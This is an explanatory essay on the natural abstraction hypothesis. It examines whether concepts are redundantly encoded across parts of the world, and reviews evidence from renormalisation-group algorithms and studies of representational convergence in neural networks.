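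*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes a less artificial case: 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on some sets of points and badly on most. A model with separate variables for the groups and clusters comes much closer to a perfect score overall, but doesn't reach it because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

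If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observations, each latent is a function of the other agent's corresponding latent and the latents above it. In the photographs, they must agree on *a* up to relabelling, but they need not agree on *b*. Bob could instead store whether *a* and *b* match, since anyone who also knows *a* can work out *b* from that. Alice and Bob must therefore agree on what spaniels are like as a whole, including what they share with other dogs, but they need not agree on the difference between spaniels and other dogs taken alone. When the scores are imperfect, information can end up in neighbouring latents, so Eisenstat's more general theorem needs a wider set of them.

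Given a good condensation, collecting all the latents that contribute to more than one observation in any set produces an approximate weakly redundant natural latent for that set. If the set contains no smaller groupings, the result is also strongly redundant. Conversely, any natural latent gives a simple condensation with at most twice the error, and the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

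Condensation is therefore more general, but it keeps the most demanding part of the definition. In a perfect condensation, any single observation must reveal every latent that contributes to it. *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* constructs a nearly perfect example from repeated rolls of biased dice, but calls for better-developed cases. Some simple systems have no perfect condensation. If two memory cells hold random bits and a third holds their parity, no two cells share any information. Giving each cell its own latent uses three bits for a system with only two bits of entropy, and any assignment that saves the extra bit gives some smaller set of cells too high a score.

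## Are high-level concepts really redundant in their parts?

A typical dog contains about 10²⁷ atoms, none of which can be identified on its own as part of a dog. A carbon atom in the dog's paw could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) treats this as a difficulty for theories based on redundancy. Whether the atoms make up a dog seems to depend on their arrangement, which would make it synergistic information, meaning information that the parts carry together but not individually.

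Gears and gases avoid this difficulty because even a small patch of metal or volume of gas is a fair sample of the whole. Many other things are more like the dog. A machine's arm might be in the same position whether the machine is digging or travelling, so someone who saw only the arm couldn't tell which it was doing. If the objection is right, the redundant information hypothesis may cover the temperature of a gas but not most everyday concepts.

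### How much of a dog is enough?

Wentworth accepts that strong redundancy over atoms is too strict for everyday concepts. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because it requires only that a dog remain recognisable after losing one atom, and people can recognise a dog from far fewer atoms than that. He wants a condition in between, such as that the dog be recognisable from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. He hoped that such a condition would imply something close to mediation, but notes that the obvious version fails, because every 2% sample can contain information that no smaller sample contains.

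The cryptographer Adi Shamir's secret-sharing method can spread a number across many parts so that small groups of them reveal nothing about it. Two points determine a straight line, so someone can hide a number as the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, then hand out other points on the line. With suitable arithmetic, any two of these points reveal the number, but one gives no information about it. More complicated curves need more points. A thousand parts could each hold one point on a curve, so that any 20 of them reveal the number but any 19 reveal nothing about it.

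Limiting the size of the parts doesn't seem to help much in ruling out such cases. Wentworth thought it might, because he believed such cases would require an enormous amount of entropy in each part. But in Shamir's scheme, each of 1,000 parts needs only about ten bits, and each of 10²⁷ parts would need only about 90.

A fixed percentage also doesn't account for where the atoms are. Biologists routinely identify animal species from a stretch of DNA about 650 letters long, which contains roughly 40,000 atoms. This is enough to tell a dog from a cat, though not reliably from a wolf. The same number of atoms from random places in the body would reveal little more than the proportions of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon, which are much the same in dogs and cats. Likewise, a reader can usually tell what a book is about from one paragraph, but would need far more letters if they came from random pages.

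A few samples scattered across a system are sometimes more informative than many samples from one part of it. For example, we might be able to tell what a machine is doing from three atoms in different arms, but not from a thousand atoms in one arm.

### Cells, organs and animals

One reply to the objection is that the redundancy is between larger parts. Someone could identify an animal as a dog from its head, paw or heart alone, though not from a single atom.

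A toy example shows how this could work. An animal has three organs with four cells each, and every cell holds one bit. The bits are random, except that the number of 1s in each organ is odd if the animal is a dog and even if it is a cat. One, two or three cells from an organ give no information about the kind of animal, but all four determine it. The organs are also independent once the kind is known, so the kind is an exact natural latent over the organs.

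But an observer has to know which cells form an organ. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 cells into three groups of four, and only one of them makes the kind strongly redundant. If she picks six cells at random, she has only a 9% chance of getting a complete organ.

Ruthenis proposes that concepts generally alternate between synergy and redundancy: the parts of a unit jointly determine some variable, several units each reveal that variable, and those units may in turn be parts of something larger. One of his examples is a set of computer programs that all do the same job in different ways. The job is redundant across the programs because any one of them reveals it. A single instruction within a program reveals very little about the job, because the job depends on how all the instructions fit together.

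For a real dog, the units would be features such as a strand of DNA, the shape of the skull and the sound of the bark. Each is enough to identify a dog, but only if the observer already knows that the thing is an ordinary animal. Otherwise she would have to check the other features too, because the head might belong to a statue or to a laboratory creature with parts from several species. Ruthenis concludes that "this is a dog" is redundant across the features given that the thing is an ordinary animal, and synergistic over them otherwise.

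The toy animal example shows this. Suppose some of the creatures an observer meets are chimeras, each of whose organs is randomly a dog's or a cat's. If 99.9% of creatures are ordinary, two organs of a creature share 0.994 bits of information, and a creature with a dog's head is 99.9% likely to be an ordinary dog. If 1% are ordinary, two organs share 0.00007 bits, and a creature with a dog's head is only 1% likely to be an ordinary dog, even though the creature itself could be identical in both cases.

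The reply about larger parts is therefore correct for dogs as people normally meet them, but it assumes suitable parts and a suitable background. Ruthenis's proposal is more ambitious because it includes a procedure for finding the parts. The procedure computes the synergistic variable for every possible group of parts, adds these variables to the original ones, and then looks for redundancy among all of them.

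He acknowledges two serious problems with this. There are far too many groups to search, since even 300 cells form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. The procedure also counts information more than once. For two random bits, it adds their XOR as a third variable, although the system has only two bits of entropy. The toy animal has ten bits of entropy, but the procedure would find 1,023 one-bit variables, nearly all of them parities that nobody would want as concepts.

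Of those 1,023 variables, only the kind of animal can be determined from each of three non-overlapping groups of cells. Searching for the variable with the highest redundancy count would therefore still find the right one, if the search were feasible.

A commenter suggested a simpler definition that drops the separate step of computing synergistic variables. Under this definition, dogness would be redundant over the sets of atoms that are each enough to recognise a dog. Ruthenis agreed that something like this seemed more correct. But the sets must not all overlap, or the definition would be trivial. For example, the parity of five cells would count as redundant over the single set that contains all five.

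### Many dogs and many windows

Another reply is to look for redundancy between dogs instead of within one. Someone who has studied a few dogs can predict the anatomy of the next one, just as someone who has taken apart a few pencils can predict what is inside another. Different dogs carry the same information about what dogs are like in general, whereas the organs of one dog share the information that it is a dog.

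Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had hoped to develop a similar theory, reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and worried that this approach was circular. If the concept of a window is whatever we could infer about one window from all the others, we seem to need the concept already to pick out the others. He wasn't sure whether the circularity was fatal.

Wentworth has answered this charge by comparing concepts with clusters in data. A clustering algorithm defines each cluster's centre by its members, and its members as the points closer to that centre than to any other. These definitions refer to each other, but together they usually allow only a few solutions.

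For example, take six animals that weigh 4, 5, 6, 28, 30 and 32 kg, and start with the bad guess that the centres of two clusters are at 4 and 5 kg. The first cluster gets only the lightest animal and the second gets the rest, so the centres move to 4 and 20.2 kg. The 5 kg and 6 kg animals are now closer to the first centre, so they join the first cluster, and the centres move to 5 and 30 kg. After that nothing changes. The algorithm has separated the small animals from the large ones without being given the labels "cat" and "dog".

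A critic replied that this only moves the problem from choosing the objects to choosing their properties. The algorithm works when given the animals' weights, but it would find nothing useful given their birthdays. Wentworth agrees that choosing properties is a separate problem, and expects the clusters to be similar across many choices. This seems plausible for dogs, which differ from cats in thousands of ways, but less so for categories that depend on one or two properties. The clustering reply still answers the charge of circularity.

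One of Soares's two further objections to the mathematics was that Wentworth's resampling theorem needs infinitely many variables, while there are only finitely many windows. Soares found an example in which the mutual information in the infinite case was not the limit of its values in finite cases. Wentworth and Lorell have since answered this objection with their translation theorem, although that theorem is about whether one latent determines another, not what resampling conserves.

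The other objection is to Wentworth's use of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which assumes that a short summary exists. Soares pointed out that even when distant things share only a small amount of information, there may be no short summary of what a set of observations reveals about it. Suppose someone repeatedly measures a length, and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which very large errors are fairly common. The length is a single number, but no fixed-size summary captures everything that a growing list of measurements reveals about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap" that he hadn't paid enough attention to.

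Soares still thought Wentworth had good intuitions and that a repaired theorem could be valuable. He mainly objected that Wentworth had presented suggestive results as though they supported much broader claims. That objection seems fair, since many of the proofs later failed or needed replacing.

### Variables that no part reveals

Some researchers who study emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack, look for synergy instead of redundancy. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) consider features calculated from a system's present state, perhaps with some noise. They call a feature causally emergent of order k if it provides information about the system's future that no group of k or fewer parts provides by itself.

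Their simplest example is a row of random bits that changes at every step, but whose parity stays the same with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, the parity at one step gives 0.53 bits of information about the parity at the next. No single bit predicts anything, and the entire row gives no information about any one bit's next value. In another example, the parity of the whole row determines the next value of one bit. They call this downward causation.

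Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts have synergistic information about its future. They also prove that no emergent feature can be a function of a single part. Under exact strong redundancy, each part alone determines the variable, so the variable can't be emergent over the same parts.

The two sides directly conflict only if they divide the system into the same parts. Suppose the toy animal's cells constantly change at random while its kind stays the same. Its kind is then emergent over the cells for groups of up to three, since no such group gives any information about it. It isn't emergent for groups of four, because an organ has four cells, and it isn't emergent over the organs at all. Rosas and colleagues themselves stress that emergence is always relative to a chosen division into parts.

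Emergence in this sense is about prediction, while Wentworth wants to know which variables many observers would find. The row of bits has an emergent parity, but someone who misses a single bit can't learn the parity, so different observers are unlikely to share it as a concept. The speed of a gear is easy to share, but on this definition it is hardly emergent over patches of the gear, because each patch gives a good estimate. The toy animal's kind is both predictive and easy to share, because it is synergistic at one level and redundant at the next.

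Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, argue that describing a system at a higher level can turn redundant information into synergistic information. They studied networks of units that switch on or off according to fixed rules, and measured how much information a network's past carries about its future. Describing the network by fewer, larger units can never increase this total, but it can increase the synergistic share. They found cases where the share rose and the total stayed the same.

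A small example shows how this can be consistent with the redundancy view. Suppose three cells hold copies of a random bit A, three others hold copies of an independent random bit B, and the output is A XOR B. No single cell gives any information about the output, but nine pairs of cells determine it. If the six cells are described by just two variables, A and B, only one pair is left. The output still shares one bit of information with its inputs, but all of it is now synergistic. The redundancy was in the copies, which are also why an observer would treat A and B as variables.

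The amount of information converted in less tidy networks depends on how redundancy is measured. Varley and Hoel used Williams and Beer's original measure, even though it tends to assign redundancy to independent sources.

### Choosing the parts

The positions of two particles can share information even when the sum and difference of those positions share none. Wentworth replied that locality favours describing the particles by their positions. Animal senses give this some support, because they receive information from particular places and don't normally mix the states of widely separated regions. Relabelling what happens inside one region doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't change what we can learn from that region about others.

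It is less clear that the reply works in general, because many overlapping local changes of description can add up to a global one. Jenner raised this difficulty and didn't see how to avoid it.

Locality also doesn't determine how large the parts should be. A cube of air 10 nanometres wide contains about 25 molecules on average, and the number varies by about 20% from one moment to the next. A cube one millimetre wide contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶, and the number varies by about six parts in a billion. Density is therefore highly redundant between neighbouring millimetre cubes, but much less so between neighbouring 10-nanometre cubes.

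One critic draws on the philosophy of physics to argue that this dependence on scale undermines the hypothesis. Even deriving the laws of heat from the motion of molecules requires choosing which details to ignore, and different observers could choose differently. Physicists describe different scales with different objects and laws, and the critic doubts that these all follow from a single description. People also collect data with instruments they built for their own purposes. On this view, similar concepts in different minds may reflect similar data at a similar scale.

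Wentworth maintains that the summary of a gas is a property of the gas and would be the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

Both sides can be partly right. The redundancy of density between millimetre cubes is a fact about air, and any observer who sampled air at that scale could discover it. But some observers may never sample air at that scale. Window glass, for example, blocks most of the infrared light that warm bodies give off, so an animal that could see only this light would have little reason to distinguish windows from walls. It could still learn the difference with other instruments, as people learned about infrared, but agreement would then depend on how much it explored.

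The observer's expectations are harder to remove than her choice of scale. In the toy animal, the proportion of chimeras determined whether the organs shared nearly one bit of information or almost none. For someone who already knows that the animal is a dog, the organs share no information. To share concepts, observers therefore need broadly similar expectations as well as a common way of dividing up the world.

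### Useless copies

Many redundant facts are useful to almost no one. A batch number may be printed on thousands of tins of tomatoes, but hardly anyone who eats the tomatoes needs to know it. One of Wentworth's readers made a similar point about an example in which one person draws arbitrary green lines and another copies them. The pattern of lines is a natural latent over the two drawings, though it doesn't seem like a natural concept.

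Another reader replied that the drawings are the problem, because they are unrelated to anything else. If many artists copied the lines, and business owners preferred this pattern while programmers preferred another, the pattern on someone's wall would be evidence of their occupation. Similarly, the batch number becomes useful if the manufacturer recalls the tins. So whether a redundant fact is worth knowing depends on its connections with other things, which a theory could in principle measure by looking for redundancy over a wider set of variables.

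How useful a concept is may also depend on what someone can do with it. Pushing one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, and shouting "stop" makes people stop. The many ways of saying "stop" have something in common, but people care about the word because of how others respond to it.

Soares expects any definition loose enough to include windows to include a great many other natural abstractions too. He thinks a mind's design, training and goals will heavily influence which ones it uses. Wentworth and Lorell treat natural latents as a basic tool for building richer structures, so they don't claim that every natural latent is a concept people would want.

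### Useful concepts with few copies

The redundancy view can mostly accommodate unique objects. There is only one Eiffel Tower, but an observer could identify it from many of its parts, from thousands of photographs, or by looking at it on any day since 1889. People can also give a unique thing a name. It takes only 33 bits to give each of eight billion people a different label, so a mind that already has the general concept of a person needs little extra information to track individuals.

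A secret is a better counterexample. The combination of a safe may exist only in the lock and in one person's memory, and it is valuable because so few copies exist. Redundancy can explain why people have the general concept of a combination, since there are many safes, but this particular combination matters a great deal to its owner even though it is stored in few places.

Legal categories are redundant because people already share them and keep records of them. In many countries, people become adults at midnight on their eighteenth birthday. Nothing in the body changes at that moment, so a doctor who examined every organ couldn't tell whether it had passed. The information is in birth certificates, passports, relatives' memories and copies of the law. An alien trying to predict human behavior would have good reason to learn this concept, but redundancy doesn't explain why the first lawmakers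 chose eighteen.

Numbers raise a different problem because, as a reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's review observed, one cannot tell from any single object in a group of three that there are three. One can look for redundancy elsewhere, such as between several counts of the same group, or between the group today and tomorrow. But this only explains how someone could know that a particular group has three members, not why the number three applies equally to rugs, planets and arguments.

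Mathematical facts don't fit the definitions. An ideal reasoner is certain that 17 is prime, so the fact has zero entropy and no mutual information with anything. Yet primes are the kind of concept one would expect different minds to discover independently. Wentworth expects the theory will have to go beyond mutual information to handle mathematical concepts. He guesses that most of its structure will carry over, but he has said he lacks the expertise to extend it himself.

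## Do learning systems find the redundantly encoded variables?

Suppose two neural networks have learned to sort photographs of animals. A researcher may be able to tell from the numbers inside the first network whether it is processing a picture of a dog, and may find that the second network represents dogs in much the same way. Neither finding explains why the networks represent dogs. They could do so because many parts of each photograph reveal the dog, because their training rewarded the answer "dog", or because both networks have the same design.

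The redundant information hypothesis requires that learning systems represent certain variables because those variables are redundantly encoded, and hardly any of the evidence addresses this. Many studies have shown that networks represent familiar things, though researchers still disagree about how similar those representations are. Far fewer studies have changed how redundant a variable is to test whether this affects what networks represent.

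### Barlow on the senses

The idea that learners exploit redundancy is decades older than the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the 1950s, soon after Claude Shannon gave redundancy a mathematical definition, the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow applied it to the brain. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a separate signal for every point would waste nerve fibres. Attneave and Barlow proposed that the nervous system recodes its messages to use fewer cells without losing information.

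Natural scenes have a lot of redundancy to exploit. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, cites an experiment in which people filled in missing pixels. The results suggested that natural images are about 50–75% redundant, but Barlow thought the true figure was probably higher because software can often compress images tenfold.

But by then Barlow had given up the idea that the brain mainly compresses its messages, partly because of anatomy. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. The cortex can't create information about the scene, so if its capacity is greater, its representation must be more redundant than that of the optic nerves.

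Barlow's other reason was that compressed messages are bad for learning. To learn whether a certain rustle usually means a predator, an animal has to keep count of how often it hears that rustle. In a compressed code, each cell is active for a large share of all inputs, so no cell is active for the rustle alone, and the counts for different events get mixed up. Twenty on-off cells can give each of a million inputs its own pattern, but in the simpler of two models he developed with a colleague, reliably counting a million kinds of input takes about a million cells.

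Barlow therefore still believed that brains have to discover redundancy, but no longer believed that they remove it. He now thought the senses should make hidden regularities explicit, for example with cells that are rarely active but signal something important when they are.

This seems to support the redundant information hypothesis, but Barlow was using Shannon's definition of redundancy, which is broader. It is the difference between the most entropy that a set of cells could have and the entropy it does have. For n on–off cells, that difference has two parts:

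n − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = [n − Σ H(Xᵢ)] + [Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)].

The first bracket measures how far individual cells are from being on half the time, which is easy to notice. The second measures the relations between cells, which can be very hard to discover. Both copies and parities contribute to the second bracket. For example, two random bits and their parity have one bit of redundancy in Shannon's sense. A brain that found every regularity in its inputs would therefore find both synergistic and redundant information.

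Barlow also came to think that the best code depends on its purpose. An engineer sending messages down a cable wants compression, while an animal choosing quickly between two paths needs a simple sign of which one leads to food. His account makes it likely that learners look for statistical structure, but it gives less reason to think that the structure alone determines which parts of it they keep.

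### An algorithm that looks for distant information

Physicists have a problem very similar to Wentworth's. To understand how a large system behaves over long distances, they repeatedly replace its many small-scale variables with fewer, larger-scale ones, using a family of methods called the renormalisation group. In a magnet, for example, they can replace each two-by-two block of spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do. For other systems, choosing which variables to keep can take great ingenuity.

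Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, automated the choice. Their algorithm receives only snapshots of a system in equilibrium, with no information about the forces in it, and works as follows:

1. Choose a small region V, skip a buffer zone around it, and call what lies beyond the buffer the environment E.
2. Look for a few new variables H, calculated from V with some randomness allowed, that maximise the mutual information I(H;E).
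3. Replace every region of the system with its own H.
4. Repeat the procedure on the smaller system that results.

The buffer keeps the algorithm from choosing variables that only predict the spins just across the border. Two small neural networks learn the probabilities of different states, one for the region alone and one for the region together with its environment. A third network uses these probabilities to choose H.

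The first test of the algorithm was on the two-dimensional Ising magnet. When it had to summarise a two-by-two block in one variable, it gave all four spins equal weight, which is the majority rule that physicists already used. The test started from grids of 128 by 128 spins and ran for up to four rounds of summarising. Grids that began below the critical temperature looked colder after each round, and those that began above it looked hotter. This located the critical temperature to within about 1%. The estimated exponent for how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

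The dimer model was a harder test. In this model, dominoes cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one domino. The positions of individual dominoes are the wrong variables for describing the model over long distances. Physicists instead use a mapping which shows that the arrangement behaves like an electric field, strong where the dominoes form a staggered pattern and averaging zero where they line up in columns. The algorithm was not given this mapping. Allowed two variables to describe an eight-by-eight region, it picked one that measured the vertical field and one that combined the vertical and horizontal fields.

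Koch-Janusz and Ringel then scattered pairs of extra spins over the grid as a distraction. The two spins in each pair were strongly correlated with each other but independent of the dominoes and of every other pair. The algorithm ignored them, because a pair carries no information about the environment.

By contrast, a standard network of the same type, trained to reproduce the snapshots as accurately as possible, used its variables on the extra spins when it had only a few, because those pairs were in the same places in every snapshot while the dominoes moved. With enough variables to cover all the pairs, it started to learn about the dominoes, but mostly picked up column-like patterns, which carry little information about the field.

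This comparison is closer to a test of the redundant information hypothesis than most work on large neural networks. Each pair of extra spins holds two copies of one bit, while the field affects the whole grid. The network that was trained to fit its data represented the bits with two copies rather than the field. Most modern networks also learn by fitting or predicting data, so one can't assume that they favor widely available information. But this network was very small, and a larger one with spare capacity could have represented both.

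### Informative is not the same as redundant

The algorithm searches for information about the environment, whether or not that information is redundant. For example, in the paper's analysis of a single row of spins, the best of several one-variable summaries of a long stretch of the row was a copy of the spin at one end. A majority vote of the two end spins gave half as much information, and a majority vote of the whole stretch gave almost none.

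For example, suppose neighbouring spins agree 95% of the time, and the nearest spin in the environment is ten places from the end of the stretch. A copy of the end spin then gives about 0.09 bits about the environment, while a vote of the two end spins, with ties settled at random, gives about 0.045 bits. The copy gives more because the end spin is close to the environment on one side. An observer in the middle of a long stretch could learn almost nothing about that spin. No bit is available everywhere in the row, so the algorithm returns the best local one.

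The same thing happened to a lesser extent in two dimensions. Given larger blocks of the magnet, the algorithm put most of the weight on spins near the edge. This makes sense, because the interior of a block can influence the rest of the magnet only through its edge. But it also reflects how near the "distant" environment was. The window was kept small to save computing time and, including the buffer, was only three times as wide as the block.

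Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, gave another reason to use this kind of summary. They proved that if the new variables keep all the information a region has about its environment, their interactions reach no farther than those between the original variables. In systems whose interactions vary randomly from place to place, such a summary also suppresses new correlations in that randomness. When they tested various summaries on rows of spins, the ones that kept more information produced simpler descriptions.

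A later extension, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), treats the chosen variables as the best compression of the information a region carries about distant parts of the system. At each temperature, the method is meant to extract the quantities that distinguish one phase of matter from another without going through all the rounds of simplification.

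These results are good evidence that information at a distance picks out the variables physicists use, at least in models simple enough to check. They are not evidence that different minds converge on the same variables, because the researchers gave the algorithm its goal. The standard network, trained on the same snapshots with a different goal, found different variables.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

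Research on convergence between ordinary neural networks has mostly ignored redundancy. The current debate began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one processes images and another text. In their view, the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

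A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, but the hundredth number in one network has no connection with the hundredth number in another. Researchers therefore compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar lists in each. They might give a thousand photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether photographs with similar lists also have captions with similar lists.

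One common measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many are on both lists. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities and gives a score between 0 and 1. Huh and colleagues reported growing agreement on both kinds of measure.

According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), some of that growth was an artifact of the way CKA measures similarity. More capable models usually represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and CKA tends to rise with the length of the list even if the models have nothing in common. For example, if two unrelated models each assigned 200 random numbers to each of 1,024 items, their CKA score would be about 0.16, but with 8,192 random numbers per item it would be about 0.89. Real representations are less spread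 out than random noise, so the effect on them is smaller but in the same direction.

Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models give 900 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling the captions among the photographs. They repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles and found the threshold score τ that only 5% of shuffles would exceed. If the raw score on the correct pairs is s, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For instance, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

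They then repeated the original study with three families of language models, five families of vision models and 1,024 pairs of images and texts, which gave 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. That measure needs little correction because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

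Models that process video showed a similar pattern, although agreement on neighbours rose only for the two largest of the four. The models did not agree on how far apart neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how everything is arranged overall.

### What exactly converges?

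*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and uses only which items are related, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The weaker result for CKA could therefore come from its global scale or from its use of numerical similarities.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, which takes 999 links for 1,000 items. They then counted the links that the two models' networks shared. Across vision and language models, agreement on these links remained after correcting for chance and generally grew with the models' capacity, just as agreement on neighbours did.

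This result is useful, but the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest network links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these connections make up at least half of its links. Two models with the same nearest neighbours will therefore have much of the network in common.

The team also tested agreement on distances. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

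where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. As they reduced τ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, agreement fell and the advantage of more capable models faded. They concluded that networks converge much more on which items are related than on distances.

The stricter settings heavily penalize even small differences in length, though. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.0001, a 1% difference reduces the weight to almost zero. Any two noisy measurements of the same distance would fail that test, for the same reason that noisy copies have no Gács–Körner common information. The gradual decline in scores between the settings is more informative than the low scores at the strictest ones.

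Even perfect agreement on neighbours would not show whether networks favour redundantly encoded information. If one model processes only the photograph and the other only the caption, they can agree only on information that the photograph and caption share. A vision model might devote most of its capacity to textures that no caption mentions, and the scores would not necessarily reflect it. To test whether networks favour shared information, researchers would also have to measure how much unshared information the networks keep.

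Other comparisons have given mixed results. Chan, Lang and Jenner list several that support convergence. Different image classifiers often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and the chess program AlphaZero came to represent concepts that human players use. But an early study of convergence found that some features appeared in one network but not in others, and repeated training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently to new tasks.

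### Shared data and shared designs

The critic who argued that similar concepts may reflect similar data makes the same argument about neural networks. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, and language models learn from text people chose to write, so both may learn about cars because people photograph and write about cars. The networks also have similar designs and a similar bias toward simple solutions. On this view, a network trained only on simulations of galaxies or folding proteins might form concepts that match none of those in an ordinary vision model.

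The critic also suspects that researchers notice the matches more than the mismatches. Many vision models contain detectors for edges and curves, but an engineer could derive these as efficient ways to describe any small patch of an image. Researchers have less evidence that models converge on more complicated concepts. Some neurons respond to combinations of unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and those combinations differ between models.

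Training networks on everything at once, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, might remove the differences, but a critic could reply that people would still have decided what to record. Data about molecules and materials would at least depend less on how people describe things, although chemists still choose which compounds to study.

Shared human data is a serious alternative to the claim that networks converge on the same concepts because the world itself imposes them, but it is less clearly an alternative to explanations based on redundancy. When someone photographs a dog, centres it in the frame and writes "my dog" underneath, she makes information about the dog redundant. Networks might then converge on dogs because people care about dogs and so produce data that encode them redundantly. This would support the redundant information hypothesis as an account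 of learning, but not the idea that other minds, with data of their own, would reach the same concepts.

Similar designs are easier to rule out as an explanation for the agreement, at least in principle, by training very different learners on the same data. The models in these studies differ in what they process and how they were trained, but nearly all are large neural networks adjusted in small steps to reduce an error. One of the vision families, CLIP, also learned from images paired with text, so its agreement with a language model is not very surprising.

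### The missing experiments

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained about the lack of major experiments on the natural abstraction hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it and more than three years after work on natural abstractions began. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks converge, and they doubted that the theory had come much closer to being tested. They sketched an experiment of their own but admitted that it had several problems.

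Wentworth replied that he was trying to reach the right theory quickly, not to build an impressive case for it, and that he ran experiments when they would help. He also pointed out that experimenters often aren't measuring what they think they are. The details he was still unsure about made it hard to know what to measure. The previous summer he had done some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, but these tested for information at a distance, not redundancy.

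The reply was reasonable while the definitions kept changing. It is weaker now that natural latents have a precise definition and, for two observations, errors that researchers can calculate for any candidate variable. They could take a variable found inside a network, divide the network's input into two parts, and calculate the variable's redundancy and mediation errors. Direct tests of this kind are still very rare. The studies of platonic representations don't provide them, because they compare networks with each other and don't measure how redundant the represented variables are in the data.

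One of Chan, Lang and Jenner's readers suggested also studying the process of learning. Two variables can be equally informative while one takes far more examples or computing time to learn. A bit with many copies is easy to find because any copy gives a clue, whereas a parity of many bits gives no clue until the learner has nearly the whole answer. Networks might therefore favour redundant variables because they find them first, even if other variables would be just as useful.

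### Changing redundancy and nothing else

An experiment could test this by giving a network two variables that are equally useful but not equally redundant. Suppose each input has six cells and depends on two hidden random bits, A and B. Five of the cells hold copies of A, each with a 10% chance of error. The sixth holds a copy of B, with a 0.86% chance of error. Taking a majority vote of the first five cells gives A with 99.1% accuracy, and reading the sixth gives B with the same accuracy.

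The network reads the cells and then answers a question about either A or B. The two questions are equally common and earn the same reward, but the network can store only one bit before it receives the question.

If the network stores A, it will answer questions about A almost perfectly and guess on the others, for an average of about 75% correct. It will do just as well if it stores B. It can also store whether both bits are 1, and guess 0 for both if they aren't, with the same average. So the rewards don't favor any of these summaries, but the redundant information hypothesis suggests that the network will tend to store A.

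The researcher would train many networks with different designs and starting points and check what each one stores. She would also need to vary the number of copies of A without changing how accurately the whole input reveals A. This would require an error rate of 5.4% per cell with three copies, or 0.86% with one copy, the same as for B. Finally, she would swap A and B, in case some networks favour certain cells for other reasons.

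In most real situations, redundancy makes a variable more useful because inputs are often incomplete. If one of the six cells, chosen at random, is missing each time, a network can still get A right 97.5% of the time, but B only about 91%. Networks should then prefer A simply because learning it brings more reward. To make the two bits equally worth learning, the researcher could raise the reward for questions about B by about 16%.

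If many kinds of network switched from learning A to learning B whenever B had more copies, even with the rewards balanced, redundancy itself would be guiding what they learn. If they learned the copied bit only when cells went missing and the rewards were equal, redundancy would matter because it makes information more useful. If the bit a network learned depended mainly on its design or starting point, agreement between networks in other experiments would need another explanation.
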